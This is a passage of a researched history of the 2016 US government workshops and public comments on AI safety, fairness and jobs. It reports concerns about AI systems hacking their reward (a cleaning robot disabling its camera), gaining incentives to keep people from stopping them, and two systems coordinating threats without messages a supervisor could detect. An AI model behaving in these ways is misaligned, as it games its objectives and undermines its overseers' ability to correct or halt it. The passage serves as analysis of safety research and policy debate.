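The AI risk community was pleased too, and MIRI called the paper a very promising research agenda. Much of it was familiar to MIRI's staff. Amodei and colleagues discussed systems that tamper with their own reward and how to keep a system from blocking its own shutdown, and they cited MIRI's work. One co-author, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Amodei told Baum that Bostrom's scenarios were roughly what would happen if a system more powerful than humans had the problems described in the paper. He described his disagreement with the community as tactical. He wanted to test a system, see how it failed, and try again.

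That method suits cleaning robots, but it works only if researchers can still correct the system after it fails, and Bostrom worried about a system that would stop them from correcting it. Work on today's reward hacking may well help with that case, as Amodei hoped. But an official who read only the paper could reasonably conclude that safety was an ordinary engineering problem that researchers would solve gradually.

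### Learning from aircraft and power plants

The workshop's other main subject was ordinary engineering. According to the National Science and Technology Council, speakers repeatedly said that AI researchers should learn from the people who build aircraft, power plants, bridges and vehicles. A system that leaves the laboratory, a "closed world" where researchers know roughly what it will encounter, enters an "open world" of objects and situations that its designers did not foresee. Safety engineers have long experience of producing evidence that a machine will be safe in those conditions.

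Part of that work is verification, or checking that a system meets its specification. A specification for two aircraft might require them to always stay at least a certain distance apart. Engineers can test this, or use formal verification to prove mathematically that the system never breaks the rule, provided their model of the aircraft is accurate. Amodei and colleagues admired researchers who had formally verified the entire federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that this is often not feasible for modern machine learning. Loos told the workshop that such proofs can take a great deal of computation because an AI system has so many possible behaviours. Often the requirement also can't be stated precisely enough to prove. For example, nobody can write a formula for what counts as a human face in a photograph.

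Validation means checking that a system that meets the specification will do what people need in real conditions. The robot with the disabled camera passes verification, because it meets the requirement that it see no mess, but it fails validation. Reward hacking is thus a kind of failure that safety engineers already knew, but training adds a new difficulty because it actively searches for high reward and so tends to find any gap between the specification and what people wanted.

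Engineers bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Bryant Walker Smith had asked makers of driverless cars for something similar in Seattle. Machine learning makes such an argument hard to maintain because test results apply only to the system and conditions that engineers tested. Distributional shift changes the conditions, and a system that keeps learning soon differs from the one they tested. Its operator would have to keep renewing the safety case or switch off the learning.

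Horvitz and Dietterich both discussed how a system could cope with situations its designers had not imagined. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the printed version of his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Dietterich (2017) distinguished "known unknowns", uncertainties that a system can explicitly reason about, from "unknown unknowns", which its model of the world leaves out. A car's software may represent the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road but not the possibility of a sinkhole. Both suggested in Pittsburgh that engineers run several different models side by side, since one may catch what another misses. Dietterich also recommended creative searches for flaws, which can uncover many problems but cannot prove that none remain.

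The National Science and Technology Council also argued that engineering fields tend to begin as a craft that depends on intuition, move on to rules of thumb and organised manufacture, and finally acquire established theory and professional training. It said machine learning was still partly at the craft stage. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because aircraft safety depends on a regulator that can refuse to let an aircraft fly, as well as on good methods. At a Pittsburgh panel on the government's role, no panellist was willing to say that the government should regulate AI designs. They preferred that it work with developers and set standards for certification.

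### Moore's lists, and the missing subject of discrimination

Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that because people cannot see how AI algorithms reach their results, extensive testing was the best protection available. He said developers should write a long list of bad outcomes and create a specialised test for each.

The council illustrated the argument with an image captioning system that had labelled some close-up photographs of dark-skinned people as gorillas. The developers had tested the system, and it was accurate on a high percentage of all photographs, but an overall average hides a rare error, however offensive. A separate test of its labels for human faces, checked by people, could have exposed the error.

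Amodei used the same incident on Conn's podcast as an example of distributional shift. He said the system had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and lowered its confidence. His remedy could catch errors that nobody had thought of, but researchers did not yet know how to make it work reliably. Moore's remedy could be used at once, but it catches only errors that someone has listed. Amodei and colleagues had doubted that designers could list every possible disruption even for a cleaning robot. If the people who write the list all have similar backgrounds, they are also likely to overlook harms that mostly affect others.

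The AI ethics community works on that last problem, but the workshop hardly touched it, and no session dealt with discrimination. After his talk, Moore was asked about mostly white people in the United States and Britain determining the ethics of AI. He had no direct answer, and said that society, regulators, manufacturers and human rights organisations would have to decide together. Datta could have contributed more than most, but he spoke in the session on mathematical models. He had just published research with Shayak Sen and Yair Zick on measuring how strongly each input influences an automated decision. In their method, an investigator feeds a system invented cases and varies one personal attribute at a time.

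Amodei and colleagues gave fairness one line in a list of related problems that also included privacy and security, and expected useful overlap with their own work. Their definition of an accident partly explains the separation. Because it depends on what the designer intended, it covers the gorilla captions, which horrified the developers, but not a tenant-screening score that works exactly as landlords wish and keeps poor families out of housing. Much of what the ethics community objected to was of this second kind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for aspects that such frameworks did not adequately address.

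### How far speakers discussed General AI

Most of the discussion of General AI took place on the first day. In a talk that Microsoft lists as *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz amused the audience by calling superintelligence the elephant in the room and saying it was the reason some people had come. He said that scientists would have to respond to the public's fears and to worried experts, but did not say whether he thought the worries were reasonable.

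Mallah made the AI risk community's case more directly. He described how a complex system might adopt intermediate goals that people did not anticipate, and argued that even a slight mismatch between its values and human ones could end very badly. He also wanted researchers to extend verification to systems that modify themselves. Nobody asked him about any of this in the discussion that followed. Le Goues said that people should deal with existing problems before talking about Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. Amodei called the long-term dangers extreme versions of accident risk and thought it was too early to work on them directly.

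An attendee who was concerned about long-term risk was surprised by how few people took it seriously. The attendee had expected a more mixed debate and had no reason to exaggerate the scepticism. Felten considered both a robot apocalypse and mass unemployment unlikely.

Some speakers worried that the public would turn against AI. Moore feared that a single accident would frighten people into demanding a freeze on AI research, while the many lives that AI saved went unnoticed. Grotto, who worked on cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, compared AI to genetically modified crops, which he believed Europeans had rejected because of a few health scares. Both men saw safety partly as a way to protect the technology from its critics. Amodei and colleagues also warned that accidents could make the public lose trust in AI, but they called such a loss of trust "justified".

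On the public day, someone asked Launchbury of DARPA whether countries racing to build advanced AI should go slowly and securely or fast and riskily. People laughed, and he answered that the United States should be fast and secure. Matheny was more receptive, and wanted benchmarks to track progress in machine learning, which he considered important for global security. He also invited research proposals from people with or without formal qualifications, including small studies that might move his agency from disbelieving an idea to only doubting it.

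## The AI Now symposium in New York, July 2016

OSTP held the last of its five public workshops at New York University on 7 July, nine days after the public day in Pittsburgh. The event, called AI Now, dealt at length with discrimination, which the Pittsburgh speakers had hardly discussed. Its co-chairs were Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who had spoken in Seattle, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group.

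### Hosts, horizon and themes

OSTP and the National Economic Council organised the symposium with the university's Information Law Institute. Google Open Research and Microsoft Research supported it, according to the announcement that Robohub reprinted. The co-chairs worked for two of the companies whose systems were under discussion. Crawford was also a senior research fellow at the institute, according to Microsoft's *Recap* (2016).

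The about 100 experts who met privately during the day had received primers on each theme beforehand, according to the AI Now Institute. CIPR, an information policy research centre in Milwaukee whose director took part, wrote that the organisers wanted to connect different communities and analyse how AI could promote equal opportunity. The second aim is close to the "equal opportunity by design" that White House officials had proposed in May.

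The free public programme ran from 5:30 to 8 p.m. Tickets had run out by the day before, according to a message in Data & Society's *Artificial Intelligence Now* (2016), and many people from that institute's network were taking part. Data & Society had co-hosted OSTP's New York event on big data in 2014, so part of the AI ethics community had already worked with OSTP in this way.

The organisers limited the discussion to the next five to ten years. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016), the purpose was to discuss crucial decisions people would have to make in that time. The limit also kept speakers focused on available evidence, because courts, employers and advertisers were already using some AI systems and researchers could describe what had gone wrong.

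The symposium's four themes were social inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. Crawford called them "the structural issues of the present" and asked who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks. In Pittsburgh, Moore had recommended more thorough testing, which can show how a system behaves but not who should control it.

The first announcement included financial markets as a fifth theme. It is unclear why the organisers dropped it. Credit scoring, the financial subject that most concerned civil rights groups, could still come up under the inequality theme.

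### The public evening

Latanya Sweeney, who directed the Data Privacy Lab at Harvard, told a story she called "The Day My Computer Was Racist". According to Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America*, a reporter interviewing her searched for her name on Google and saw an ad offering her arrest record. Sweeney had never been arrested, and the advertiser's database did not contain her name. She then ran a study and found that such ads appeared significantly more often with names common among black people.

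According to Inverse, Google's software showed an advertisement more often when more people clicked on it. If people clicked on arrest advertisements more often after searching for a black person's name, the software learned to pair the two, and more people then saw them together. This could happen without anyone at Google intending it. In Washington, Dietterich had described a similar problem with arrest records, which partly reflect where police choose to patrol.

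Sweeney said she had talked to Google about changing the software. "They chose not to do so," she told the audience, according to GeekWire. In Pittsburgh, Amodei and colleagues had defined an accident as harm that a system's designers did not expect. If Sweeney's account is right, the advertisements stopped being an accident in that sense once Google knew about them, and the obstacle from then on was the company's decision rather than a lack of technical methods.

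To fix this, she wanted elected officials to control the norms that AI systems follow. She also wanted algorithms that outsiders could examine and test, perhaps with some kind of warranty, and mentioned the safety tests and Consumer Reports reviews that physical products go through. Moore had wanted developers to test their own systems more carefully, but that would not have helped here, since Google already had the result.

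Sweeney and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, discussed health data. DeepMind was working with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on a program that would learn from a million digitised eye scans to recognise early signs of disease, including damage from diabetes. Suleyman said that an independent panel reviewed the company's work in Britain, that British privacy rules were stricter than American ones, and that DeepMind had set up forums to hear from patients and clinicians. Sweeney replied, with some sarcasm, that he could start much faster in the United States, where "you just get the data".

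Sweeney exaggerated, because federal law had restricted how American hospitals and insurers share medical records for more than a decade. But that law does not cover many other companies that hold health information. She said she wanted everything she could squeeze out of the technology, and that the problem was public policy, which had fallen behind.

Lucy Suchman, who studied human-machine interaction at Lancaster University, questioned whether some of the technology was wanted at all. Robots that look after elderly people were a popular example of what AI might do. According to GeekWire, she asked what reason anyone had to think that a robot "could engage in the work of care". She suggested more inventive living arrangements for old people, or better pay for their carers. Most speakers at the earlier workshops had discussed how to make an application safe or fair. Suchman's objection applies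 even to a safe and fair robot, because the money might do more good elsewhere.

Nicole Wong, who had been deputy chief technology officer before Felten, said that many people, including AI researchers, worried about a "growing asymmetry in power" between those who use big data and the people it affects. Roy Austin of the Domestic Policy Council said AI could greatly improve policing or lead to serious abuses of privacy, and he asked who would have access to police data and for how long. Panellists raised the same questions about footage from officers' body cameras, but none of them had an answer that the government was ready to adopt.

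### Furman's speech

Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, gave the main speech on labour. The Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016) appeared at 2:59 p.m., so he probably spoke to the experts before the public arrived.

Furman rejected both very gloomy and very hopeful forecasts. Few of the jobs that existed in the 1700s remain, he said, yet about 95 percent of people who want work can find it. But he thought this answered only part of the worry, because people might keep their jobs only by being "willing to do them for lower wages". He gave the example of self-service kiosks replacing grocery cashiers, which can push down pay for low-skilled workers even if they all find other work. In the short run, he added, some would stop working or looking for work.

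Even so, Furman wrote that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it. He was concerned about slow growth in productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour, which largely determines how fast living standards can rise. US productivity had grown by 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 but by only 1.0 percent a year in the decade after 2005, and growth had slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies. Furman wanted faster innovation to reverse the slowdown, and government policy to limit the inequality that might follow.

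His argument depends heavily on those policies. He opposed a universal basic income, a regular government payment to every adult, because he thought it gave up on people's ability to adapt. He preferred education, training and help with finding work. But the United States spent only 0.1 percent of its national income on programmes that help people change jobs, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in other wealthy countries, and the American share had fallen by more than half in 30 years. These figures come from a report that Furman's council helped write five months later.

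### The December report on jobs

The October report had recommended a separate study of AI and the economy by the end of the year, according to the White House post *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which announced the finished study on 20 December. Furman and Holdren were among the five officials who signed it. The study, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), quotes Furman's New York speech and cites research on the decline of routine jobs by Henry Siu of the University of British Columbia, who had spoken on that subject at the symposium.

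Its best-known figures are two estimates of how many American jobs AI might threaten over the next decade or two. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could take over, and concluded that 47 percent of jobs were at risk. Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated 9 percent. Their figure was lower mainly because they treated an occupation as a set of tasks, some of which a machine may take over while a person continues to do the rest. The officials did not choose between the estimates.

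If the job losses in the 47 percent estimate were spread evenly over 10 to 20 years, between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of American jobs would disappear each quarter. Closing or shrinking businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of jobs each quarter, while other businesses created slightly more. This helps explain why the officials thought the economy could cope, provided that the losses did not come too quickly or fall on a few occupations whose workers could not easily move. Individual workers might fare much worse. People who lost their jobs when a plant closed or a company moved still earned at least 10 percent less a decade or more later.

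The officials expected the harm to fall mostly on people with low pay and little education. Using Frey and Osborne's data, they reported that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent of those paying more. However, their chart labels the same figures "median probability of automation". If 83 percent is the median probability, half of the low-paid jobs have at least an 83 percent chance of automation, and the share of jobs under pressure could be higher or lower than 83 percent. The OECD researchers found a similar pattern by education. They estimated that 44 percent of workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

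In the study, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that self-driving vehicles could eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million driving jobs. For each occupation, its economists considered how much of the work did not involve driving. They thought 80 to 100 percent of heavy truck drivers' jobs were threatened, but only 30 to 40 percent of school bus drivers' jobs, because someone would still need to look after the children. The estimate does not account for new jobs, and the council warned that the change might take decades.

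The officials proposed investing in AI, educating and training people for new work, and supporting workers through the change with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance and more bargaining power. They also considered a future in which AI greatly reduces the need for human labour and society has to distribute income by some means other than wages. They called this speculative, and wrote in their covering letter that machines were unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

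The officials returned to the concerns of the AI ethics community in a passage on hiring. Some employers train software on data about their successful employees and use it to find similar applicants. If the existing staff are not very diverse, the software may unfairly exclude applicants who differ from them. The officials wrote that "additional statutory or regulatory protections" might be worth exploring, which went a little further than their colleagues' big data report in May.

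### The AI Now report

Crawford and Whittaker wrote up the symposium with Madeleine Clare Elish, Solon Barocas, Aaron Plasek and Kadija Ferryman. Their 25-page *AI Now Report* is dated 22 September 2016, 20 days before the October report. Crawford lists it as tabled with OSTP.

The six writers distinguished two ways in which data can make an AI system biased. First, the data may give an inaccurate picture of the world, for instance because whoever collected them left people out. *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (Crawford, 2016), a New York Times article, had explained that a system that learns from photographs of mostly white people will have more difficulty recognising other faces. Second, the data may accurately record an unfair world. The hiring software in the December report is an example, since its records of who succeeded at a company may be correct.

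The two problems need different remedies. Developers can improve face recognition by adding more varied photographs. More records from the same employer would only reinforce the pattern the hiring software has already learned, so somebody has to decide what fair hiring would look like. The distributional shift that Amodei had discussed in Pittsburgh applies only to the first problem, where the faces differ from the training data. The hiring software may process the same kinds of applicants that were in its training data and reject the same ones.

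Several of the report's eight recommendations are about finding out what AI systems do. Crawford, Whittaker and their co-authors wanted research into how to measure a system's accuracy and fairness, before and after it goes into use, and how people could learn of an automated decision and contest it. They also wanted better methods of assessing the social and economic effects of AI. Government agencies could use these methods in investigations and enforcement.

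The six writers also recommended legal protection for researchers who audit these systems. They asked the government to clarify that neither the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act nor the Digital Millennium Copyright Act was meant to restrict research into AI accountability. The first law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and the second restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who tests a job site with invented applicants may break the site's terms of use and, on a broad reading of the first law, commit a crime. Outside auditors, including anyone who uses Datta's method, need legal protection most when a company will not cooperate.

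They also recommended designing AI systems with the communities that the systems affect. This partly answers the question that Moore could not answer in Pittsburgh, about mostly white people determining the ethics of AI. Tenants, for example, are likely to think of harms from a tenant-screening program that its programmers would miss. But the proposal leaves open who may speak for a community and whether the community can refuse a system, so a landlord could consult tenants and still install the program over their objections.

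The six writers also recommended giving more people access to the data, computing power and training that AI development requires, bringing more diverse people and more academic disciplines into the field, updating professional codes of ethics, and teaching civil rights to computer science students. They wanted new standards of fair treatment for workplaces where AI systems manage employees, a different concern from the December estimates of how many jobs machines might take over or change. They proposed looking into alternative ways of distributing income, which Furman had been reluctant to do.

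OSTP could act on the requests for research, but Congress would have to amend the two laws, or prosecutors and courts would have to read them narrowly.

### "Near-term" as a division of labour and as a criticism

OSTP used the near-term focus to divide topics among its events, just as it chose a separate city for the workshop on safety and control. Felten's office had put "near-term" in the event's title by 3 May, and the first announcement already gave a horizon of five to ten years.

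Crawford was more critical in a New York Times article published on 26 June, the day before the Pittsburgh meetings began. She wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" and "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

Her most serious example was ProPublica's investigation of software that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. The software was twice as likely to wrongly mark black defendants as high risk, and twice as likely to wrongly mark white defendants as low risk. Judges could do little to understand the scores because the company kept its formulas secret. Crawford attributed the attention given to superintelligence to affluent white men. In the closing passage, which Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that they were the loudest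 voices on the subject and that an artificial "apex predator" was perhaps the biggest threat to them. She wrote that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias.

The ProPublica findings show that current systems can do serious harm, but not that long-term research makes the harm worse. It would do so only if it took money or attention away from work on discrimination. Musk's $10 million is weak evidence of this, because he gave it out of worry about advanced AI and might not otherwise have spent it on auditing court software. The argument is stronger for attention, because officials and journalists have only so much of it. But within the White House initiative, concern about the long term had hardly drawn attention away from discrimination. Discrimination had come up in Seattle and Washington and was a main theme in New York, while superintelligence had no workshop of its own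 and met with scepticism even in Pittsburgh.

Her point about affluent white men is more persuasive as an explanation of what gets overlooked than as a reason to dismiss the danger of superintelligence. People whom risk scores never harm may well be slower to notice the problem with them, but whether a superintelligence would resist correction does not depend on who worries about it.

The two agendas had some connections. The *AI Now Report* cites Horvitz's Pittsburgh talk in its discussion of transparency, and Horvitz and Crawford both worked for Microsoft. But the ten-year horizon left out the AI risk community's main argument about timing. If control had to come before superintelligence, as Bostrom argued, a danger several decades away could still require research in 2016. According to press accounts, Suleyman talked about healthcare that evening in New York, though he would have known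 this argument because he and DeepMind's other founders had attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico.

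## The public comments of summer 2016

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared on 27 June in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. Anyone could reply, whereas the organisers of the five workshops chose the speakers. Replies did not have to keep to a ten-year horizon, but they were due by 22 July and limited to 2,000 words.

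The notice listed eleven topics. The first four matched the workshops announced in May. The next five were about research and training, including gaps in the science, useful data sets and how universities could keep their AI staff. The tenth was about prizes and other ways to create a market for useful applications, and the last was for any other information.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) gave safety its own topic in its request for comments, but not discrimination or privacy. It mentioned criminal justice only as a field in which AI could improve government services. Shannon Vallor of Santa Clara University, who advised technologists and policymakers on ethics, called it "striking and concerning" that the announcement left out research ethics. Her comment appears in OSTP's file of public responses, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*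 (2016).

### Who answered

OSTP received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry, according to Felten and Lyons (2016), who released them on 6 September. That was about twice the 76 it had received on big data in 2014. The government published 10,068 responses to its 2025 request for comments on an AI Action Plan, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research.

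The first 95 numbered responses in the 2016 file came from 88 respondents, because six people wrote more than once. The table sorts these 88 by the affiliation they gave. People who named no employer count as individuals, as do two who used obvious pseudonyms ("Concerned Truck Driver" and "Master Yoda").

| Kind of respondent, responses 1 to 95 | Number |
|---|---|
| Businesses and their employees | 28 |
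| Universities, research centres and teaching hospitals | 25 |
| Individuals | 20 |
| Non-profit organisations and professional societies | 7 |
| Government and military employees | 3 |
| Unclear | 5 |
| Total | 88 |

The figure for businesses overstates how many companies took a position, since some employees wrote only for themselves. The other 66 responses probably include a larger share of organisations. Response 35 is dated 4 July, and response 74 was being written on 20 July. If the numbers follow the order of arrival, more than half of the responses came in the last three days, when organisations that needed internal approval were likely to finish. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, is number 103.

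Many individuals wrote only a line or two. One asked whether the officials had seen *Terminator*. Another advised them to use "Clarke's three laws", apparently meaning the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. At least five of the 88 respondents wanted the government to introduce or consider a basic income, which Furman opposed. A researcher in Helsinki hoped for AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and explain the proof.

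### What the AI risk organisations asked for

Richard Mallah had been the only speaker from an AI risk organisation at the Pittsburgh workshop, but MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI all wrote to OSTP that summer. OpenAI was a new non-profit company that built AI systems and studied their safety.

Andrew Critch, a research fellow at MIRI, defined intelligence as a machine's general capacity to make highly effective decisions towards an objective. Like Bostrom, he worried that a very capable machine whose objective did not fit human interests could change society drastically and permanently. Critch called the problem of preventing this "value alignment", a term he took from Stuart Russell.

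Critch then argued that work should begin at once because a new field of research takes a long time to develop. Surveys of experts gave median dates between 2040 and 2050 for when superhuman AI would become possible, though he considered these dates highly uncertain. The New York symposium's ten-year limit had excluded this argument.

Critch welcomed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but thought that some dangers would not appear in current systems. He gave an example from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. Two AI systems might run simulations of each other, or prove theorems about each other's behaviour. Each could then work out what the other would do, and they could cooperate or make threats without exchanging any messages for a supervisor to detect.

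Critch therefore rejected, for the most advanced systems, the method Dario Amodei had recommended in Pittsburgh of testing a system, seeing how it failed and trying again. He said that machine learning researchers had made rapid progress by building things to see what happened, but that nobody should build a superintelligent machine that way. He wanted a theory that could predict how such a machine would behave before anyone switched it on, even for a test. He also wanted researchers to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

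His advice to government was cautious, and he did not ask for any regulation of AI. He thought that public fear was not yet justified and would do harm, because experts who suddenly face criticism become defensive and commit themselves to hasty opinions, for example that the problem is unimportant. He suggested supporting scientific conferences instead. He also worried that a race between companies or countries would leave too little time to solve the alignment problem. He wanted them to be ready to cooperate but admitted that he did not know how to achieve this.

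MIRI later published excerpts from the responses that dealt with safety and long-term outcomes. In one, Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute offered four "shovel ready" research topics, a term for public works that can start once funded. Two of the topics, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also in "Concrete Problems".

Another was interruptibility. A program that receives reward over time may receive less if someone stops it, so training can give it an incentive to keep people from stopping it. The institute was working with Google DeepMind on ways to remove that incentive, so that people could halt even a very capable system in an emergency.

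The last topic was value learning, in which a system infers what people want without being told. This is difficult because people do not always act on their own preferences. A system that watched someone trying to give up smoking might conclude from each lapse that the person wanted more cigarettes. These projects were small enough for a government research agency to fund, whereas Bostrom's book had made controlling a superintelligence look like an immense philosophical problem.

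Mallah, replying for the Future of Life Institute, compared a badly specified goal to the wish of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He noted that people giving instructions leave out whatever they take for granted. He thought that adding a fourth and fifth rule to Asimov's three would only delay the problem, because the system would find the next easiest way around them. He asked for much more research in many fields, including formal verification and methods for explaining a system's decisions.

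He also made an economic proposal that did not depend on superintelligence. Because jobs might disappear faster than displaced workers could retrain, he wanted the government to set up a means of support in advance, starting at or near zero, and increase it as needed. He firmly opposed giving AI systems legal rights, arguing that this would give power to whoever acted through them and confuse who was accountable. Two individual respondents worried instead that people might create minds capable of suffering and then mistreat them.

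Ian Goodfellow submitted OpenAI's response, which he wrote with colleagues and Jack Clark, a Bloomberg reporter. It covered more immediate problems. They asked for public funding for research on systems that learn their users' values, but gave more space to computer security. An attacker can alter a photograph of a stop sign so that a program classifies it as a yield sign, even though people see no difference. The attacker does not need access to that program. He can train his own system and find images that fool it, and those images will often fool other systems too. Goodfellow and his co-authors wanted the government to test its own systems for this weakness, starting with systems such as military self-driving vehicles.

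They also said that machine learning funders and conferences tended to classify such work as security research, while those in security classified it as machine learning. OSTP was well placed to remove this obstacle, and OpenAI suggested paying conferences to create categories that covered both.

OpenAI gave a far gloomier economic forecast than Furman. It predicted that AI would eventually make most people permanently unemployable, and that some of the change would be sudden. It recommended that the government plan for a rapid fall in employment the way it plans for natural disasters and terrorist attacks.

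OpenAI also warned that if other countries took the lead in AI, they would be able to "out-smart us", and it asked for easier immigration for researchers. Immigration might well help safety research, but an official who took the warning seriously would want the United States to move faster, which is what Critch feared countries would do.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, estimated that about 10,000 scientists were trying to make machines more capable, while only about 100 people worked entirely on their safety. He was most worried about people who would make AI harmful on purpose, including armies, criminals, doomsday cults and unethical safety researchers who might want to secure their funding.

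Gordon Irlam, who ran a charitable foundation, tried to calculate when computers could imitate a brain. IBM's TrueNorth chip used about 5,400 transistors for each simulated neuron, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so simulating a whole brain would take roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁴ transistors. Factories worldwide made about 2.5 × 10²⁰ transistors in 2014, enough for about 540,000 brains. Irlam estimated that running one would cost $700 an hour. If costs fell tenfold every eight years, that would drop to 70 cents an hour by 2040.

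These figures cover only hardware, and Irlam acknowledged that scientists knew very little about how neurons connect into larger circuits. He thought they might learn enough in 15 to 25 years, partly through MICrONS, a $100 million project to map a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and use the results to improve machine learning. The project belonged to IARPA, the intelligence research agency that Jason Matheny had represented in Pittsburgh. Irlam wanted the government to fund such work only if it could be sure that the benefits outweighed the risks, whereas the AI risk organisations mostly asked it to fund more research.

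### The sceptics' case

OSTP published the responses together in September, so the sceptics and the AI risk organisations were not replying to each other, but they still disagreed on several specific points.

According to the excerpts that MIRI published, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that fear of rogue AI rests on the idea that machines can acquire a will and consciousness. This is a poor answer to Critch or Mallah, whose arguments don't require consciousness, only a machine that pursues a badly specified objective very effectively.

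Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, raised a better objection. He wrote that nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI, so officials should not describe it as if it were known. Critch's surveys do not answer this objection, because they estimate when superhuman AI might arrive, not how likely it is to cause a disaster. Hagemann and Critch largely agreed, however, on the tone of public debate. Hagemann quoted the Future of Life Institute with approval because it had recommended supporting safety research instead of slowing the technology down.

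The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. It feared that exaggerated hopes would lead people to use AI carelessly, and that disappointment would then turn them against research. Critch's dates of 2040 to 2050 were also decades away, so the disagreement was mainly about whether to start preparing that early.

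One of these responses came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the professional society that had co-hosted the Washington workshop. Stephen Smith wrote on its behalf that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. But the association also said that research to make AI safer was urgently needed, and proposed a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Because of what had happened in high-speed financial trading, it wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. That would restrict how people use AI, which is more than Critch asked for.

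The association and MIRI both wanted safety research, but for different reasons. The association held that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. If so, the methods that engineers use for aircraft and power plants should also work for AI, and researchers can improve them as systems develop. Critch believed that the most serious problems would first appear in systems too powerful to correct by trial and error. His examples were theoretical in 2016, so engineers had no such failures to study, and nobody could prove him wrong from experience with ordinary machines.

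Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, of the universities of Virginia and Bergamo, questioned the language of the debate. Researchers call a program "autonomous" when its next step depends on earlier results or on data from its surroundings, but the public takes the word to mean that it has free will. They pointed out that a robot vacuum cleaner may take an unpredictable path but will certainly not climb the wall, because its program and motors do not allow it. They also criticised "sociotechnical blindness", the habit of forgetting that people decide what to build, how to connect it and where to use it.

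That is a useful correction to talk of AI developing by itself, but it is most reassuring for machines with few possible actions. Reward hacking happens within the limits of the program, as when the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems" disables its camera, and those limits are very wide for a system that can write software or move money.

Companies did not all share the Chamber's view. X, the research company formerly called Google X, wrote that "Concrete Problems" had identified the right technical challenges. Manuel Beltran, replying for Boeing, said that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". His response also added some experience missing from the Pittsburgh workshop, where no aircraft maker had spoken. He recalled that in 2010 a Fire Scout, an unmanned military helicopter, had gone out of control over Washington when its built-in safeguards failed. Boeing was working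 on a separate device that would monitor a drone's flight controls and take over if the drone behaved unexpectedly.

Beltran considered learning systems effectively untestable, because no test can prove that they will never do something wrong. He suggested licensing them as governments license drivers, after statistical tests in many situations, and building each around a small fixed program that nobody could override. His proposal differs from aircraft certification, which suggests that even someone in the aviation industry saw limits to that model.

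### Fairness, privacy and accountability

Individual scholars raised some of the AI ethics community's concerns with OSTP. Vallor wrote that fears of superintelligence too often hid the ethical problems that needed attention now. Her list included hidden biases in policing, lending and housing, the effect of AI on jobs, and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. She asked for research grants in AI ethics, collaboration between ethicists and engineers, and training for regulators. Like Bostrom, she wanted OSTP to fund a neglected field.

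Gisela Wilson of the University of Wisconsin cited Kate Crawford, danah boyd and ProPublica's investigation of court software. She blamed much of the harm on the pursuit of corporate profit and proposed an ethical "filter", a second algorithm built by independent researchers. It would examine the people the first algorithm rejected and look for signs of bias. This resembles Oren Etzioni's suggestion in Seattle that one AI system could monitor another and has the same weakness, because someone would still have to check the filter. Wilson also wanted algorithms to examine institutions, including how fairly they distribute resources, more than the people who depend on them.

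Henry Claypool, of a disability policy centre at the University of California, San Francisco, worried that disabled people would miss the benefits of AI. He complained that the fears of comfortable people dominated the discussion, while those who might gain most from smart homes or better coordinated care were least likely to be heard. Many of them were poorly represented in data, and he wanted the government to correct this.

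Other respondents wanted to use AI for purposes the ethics community considered dangerous. Chris Nicholson of the software company Skymind mentioned the "negative publicity" about criminal risk scores but expected better algorithms and bigger data sets to make "pre-crime units possible". He also wanted every algorithm used by courts and police to be transparent. But bigger data sets would not solve the problem Tom Dietterich had described in Washington if they still mainly reflected where police had chosen to patrol.

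Nick Brestoff of the company Intraspexion proposed software trained to warn employers of possible discrimination or harassment before a case reached court. He had sent the idea to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in June and received no answer.

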